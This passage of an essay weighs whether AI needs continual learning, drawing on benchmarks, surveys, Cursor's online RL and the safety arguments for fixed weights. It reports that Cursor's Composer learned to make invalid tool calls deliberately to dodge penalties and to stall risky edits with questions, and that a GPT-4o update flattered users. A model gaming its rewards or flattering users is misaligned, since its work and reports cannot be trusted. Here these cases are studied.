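If the returning developers really did go from losing time to saving it, better models and software were enough, without the models' weights changing during use. The newer agents may also have made more use of written notes about each project. Such an improvement would count against the idea that AI must learn on the job before it can help people who know their code well. The comparison doesn't measure how much more AI would help if it could learn on the job.

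Workers report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them about three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

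### Why people still step in

OpenAI's September 2026 figures show that its agents still need help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate the length of each task and judge whether the agent succeeded.

The company doesn't break the interventions down by cause. A researcher might step in to supply a fact that only they know, to correct a mistake, or because they have changed their mind. Learning on the job would help with missing facts only if the agent could have picked them up earlier, and with mistakes if the agent had made them before.

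OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, but this would happen even if every hour of work were equally risky. If each hour's worth of work had an 11% chance of requiring an intervention, regardless of what came before, a one-hour task would need help 11% of the time and a six-hour task 50% of the time (1 − 0.89⁶). An agent that learned nothing between tasks could therefore improve a lot just by making fewer errors per hour. Success rates generally rose between January and July, though OpenAI doesn't report how often a human assistant would need help with the same tasks.

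OpenAI could find out how much missing memory matters by checking how often researchers tell an agent something they told it in an earlier session. If this happens often, better notes or updated weights would save them time. If most of their corrections are new, the agent probably needs better judgment.

### Working through a screen

If Patel's argument about grindability is right, models should be worse at operating ordinary software than at programming. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests them on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

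Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the benchmark, where the typical task takes about two minutes. Its average partial score on the new tasks was 54.8%. If the completed tasks account for 20.6 of those points, the tasks it failed earned an average of 43% of the available credit, so it was usually far from finishing when it failed. These results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

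Programming agents do much better than computer-use agents on long tasks. METR's time horizons for leading models had already reached many hours by then. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because METR's horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, while *OSWorld 2.0* requires an agent to satisfy all of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that computer use lags behind programming.

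Patel's explanation is plausible, because building practice environments for this work is laborious. The *OSWorld 2.0* team built imitations of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, and two other people worked through each task to check it. Patel expects AI to make such imitation sites cheaper to build. But when the team asked a language model to propose tasks, the model often invented unrealistic files or strung together unrelated steps, so writing realistic tasks may be harder to automate than building the websites.

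Dwarkesh Podcast also lists a shortage of good visual training data as an explanation for the lag. The rules of the test also affect results. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the main official results come from agents that typically use only screen actions such as clicking and typing. Its own agent can also run written commands, which are often a quicker way to search or change files. Short computer tasks, meanwhile, have become much easier for AI. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised agents can now complete nearly all of AndroidWorld's simpler tasks, which involve a single phone app. This fits Patel's account as well, because developers can reset and repeat that environment as often as they like.

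Most failures on *OSWorld 2.0* don't seem to come from a lack of on-the-job learning. Agents forgot instructions from earlier in the same task, missed new messages, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. Better use of the context window would help with the forgotten instructions. The other faults look like poor working habits, which developers could address through training before release.

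The agents did worst when they had to work out something nobody had told them. In the expense claim task, for example, the employee's details are in an old report. Somebody who had filed last month's claim would know where to look, but a short note giving the location would also help.

### Companies that blame the lack of learning

Some business surveys directly link disappointing results from AI tools to the tools' failure to learn. The best known is *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from NANDA, a project at MIT, which became famous for its claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. According to Fortune (2025), its lead author, Aditya Challapally, said that generic tools such as ChatGPT suit individuals because they are flexible, but stall in companies because they don't learn from or adapt to the way people work there.

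The study is weaker than its fame suggests. It used 52 interviews and 153 survey responses from senior managers, although Fortune described the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The 95% figure is also misleading. The report says that 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised AI tools, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had put one into production. If these are shares of the same organisations, a quarter of those that ran a pilot put a tool into production. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) covers the backlash but repeats the claim that 95% of pilots never reach production.

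The same report also found that nearly 40% of organisations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. These tools had much the same inability to learn, so that inability can't fully explain why specialised tools did worse. However, a company can count a chatbot as deployed more easily than a system that has to change how a department works. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which gives it an interest in the diagnosis.

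Managers may also mean several things when they say a tool doesn't learn. It might have no access to the company's files, forget a preference between sessions, or never get better at the job. An administrator could fix the access problem by changing permissions, and a file of notes might fix the forgotten preference. Only the failure to get better at the job clearly resembles Patel's problem.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) draws on a much larger survey, of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. But the report is designed to document how customers adopt AI, not to explain why projects fail, and OpenAI sells the tools being studied.

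Amodei thinks much of the delay in adopting AI comes from the ordinary difficulty of changing a large organisation, which has to get legal approval, set up accounts, change security permissions and rewrite old software. He points out that start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies do. Both get the same model, so its ability to learn can't explain the difference.

Patel calls this explanation "cope". He says companies go to considerable trouble to hire people, and an AI worker should be easier to bring in because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Amodei's argument explains why some companies are slower than others, but not why even the fastest adopters still need so many people.

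### Products that train on their users

Cursor, the company behind the editor that METR's developers used, already trains some of its models on live use. One of these models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit as they type, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company uses people's reactions as a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

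0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Because the model is trained on-policy, Cursor needs user reactions to each new version before it can train again. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main improvement was fewer interruptions from bad Tab suggestions.

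Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts people's responses into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it to users if it shows no serious decline. In a comparison between versions, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and reported by the company itself, and they don't show whether improvements continue to build up over months.

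The model also learned two unwanted behaviors. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task and thereby avoid a penalty. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor noticed this second problem by monitoring the model and changed the rewards.

Cursor has shown that a company can improve its product by repeatedly updating a model's weights from real work. But these updates pool experience from a very large number of people. Because feedback is noisy, training needs large batches, in which one programmer's dislike of long comments has almost no effect. Patel's editor would get only a few hundred remarks in six months, all from one employer. Cursor says it is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would come closer to what Patel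 wants.

The company also benefits from fast feedback, since users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but more informative because users will be judging finished work.

Most other AI companies release a named model every few months, which can be a slower way to learn from deployment. If a lesson arises at a random time, the average delay before a release includes it is half the interval between releases plus the time needed for training and testing. With a release every three months and two months of preparation, that is three and a half months. A new employee who took that long to respond to each correction would probably lose the job, but the delay would be short enough for a general lesson about how people use spreadsheets.

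A new release doesn't necessarily build on what the previous one learned. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. If a developer returns to the original weights each time, it has to keep the earlier training data, or something derived from it, and teach the new model the same things again.

### Reasons to leave the weights alone

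Developers may avoid updating a model during use even if they know how, partly because of safety testing. Transformer reports that at Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models kept learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Cursor deals with this by testing every update, but checking for a decline in programming ability within a five-hour cycle is much easier than checking whether a powerful general model has become dangerous.

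In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan of Google DeepMind argues that many methods of evaluation and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) assume a single base model that doesn't change. Developers usually teach a model good behaviour near the end of training, for example with RL based on human preferences. Later updates could partly undo this work, just as ordinary fine-tuning made Kalajdzievski's model refuse fewer harmful requests. For solutions, Chan draws on research into forgetting and on the philosopher W. V. Quine's idea that beliefs form a connected web. If a model's knowledge is connected in a similar way, changing one part may require changes elsewhere that a test of the new fact alone would miss.

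User feedback can also make a model worse even when nobody intends harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version did well in the company's automatic tests and in a small user trial, but it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. An attacker could corrupt a model by giving false feedback from many accounts.

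Privacy limits what data developers can train models on. The most useful records of a job are often confidential, and a shared model trained on one company's emails might later repeat them to a competitor. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic trained on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, but excluded business customers' data by default. The records most like Patel's six months of editing were therefore mostly unavailable for training.

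Keeping a separate set of weights for each customer would reduce this risk but cost more. At 140 gigabytes each, a million full copies of a model with 70 billion weights would take 140,000 terabytes. LoRA adapters are far smaller, and Transformer compares the size of one to a short iPhone video. At 100 megabytes each, a million adapters would take 100 terabytes, which a large company could easily afford. Testing a million slightly different models for safety would be much harder than storing them, and each adapter would have only one customer's data to learn from.

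Amodei has suggested that AI might be safer without continual learning. In February 2026, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that fixed weights make alignment easier, because the millions of copies at work are all the same agent, and that models that learned on the job would bring new alignment problems. He doubted that continual learning was necessarily needed and raised the possibility of an international agreement to avoid it. He was sceptical that countries would reach one, but thought the idea was at least not "dead on arrival".

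This seems inconsistent with what he told Patel the same month, that Anthropic was working on the problem and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. But a company can research something and still decide not to release it, so if leading products still have frozen weights in 2028, outsiders won't know whether the developers failed to find a safe method or chose not to use one.

Fixed weights also guarantee less than Amodei's remark suggests. An agent that keeps notes can behave differently after a month of work, and copies with different notes can behave differently from each other. An agreement that covered only the weights would not restrict this kind of learning. Inspectors could at least read the notes, which is much easier than interpreting changes to billions of weights.
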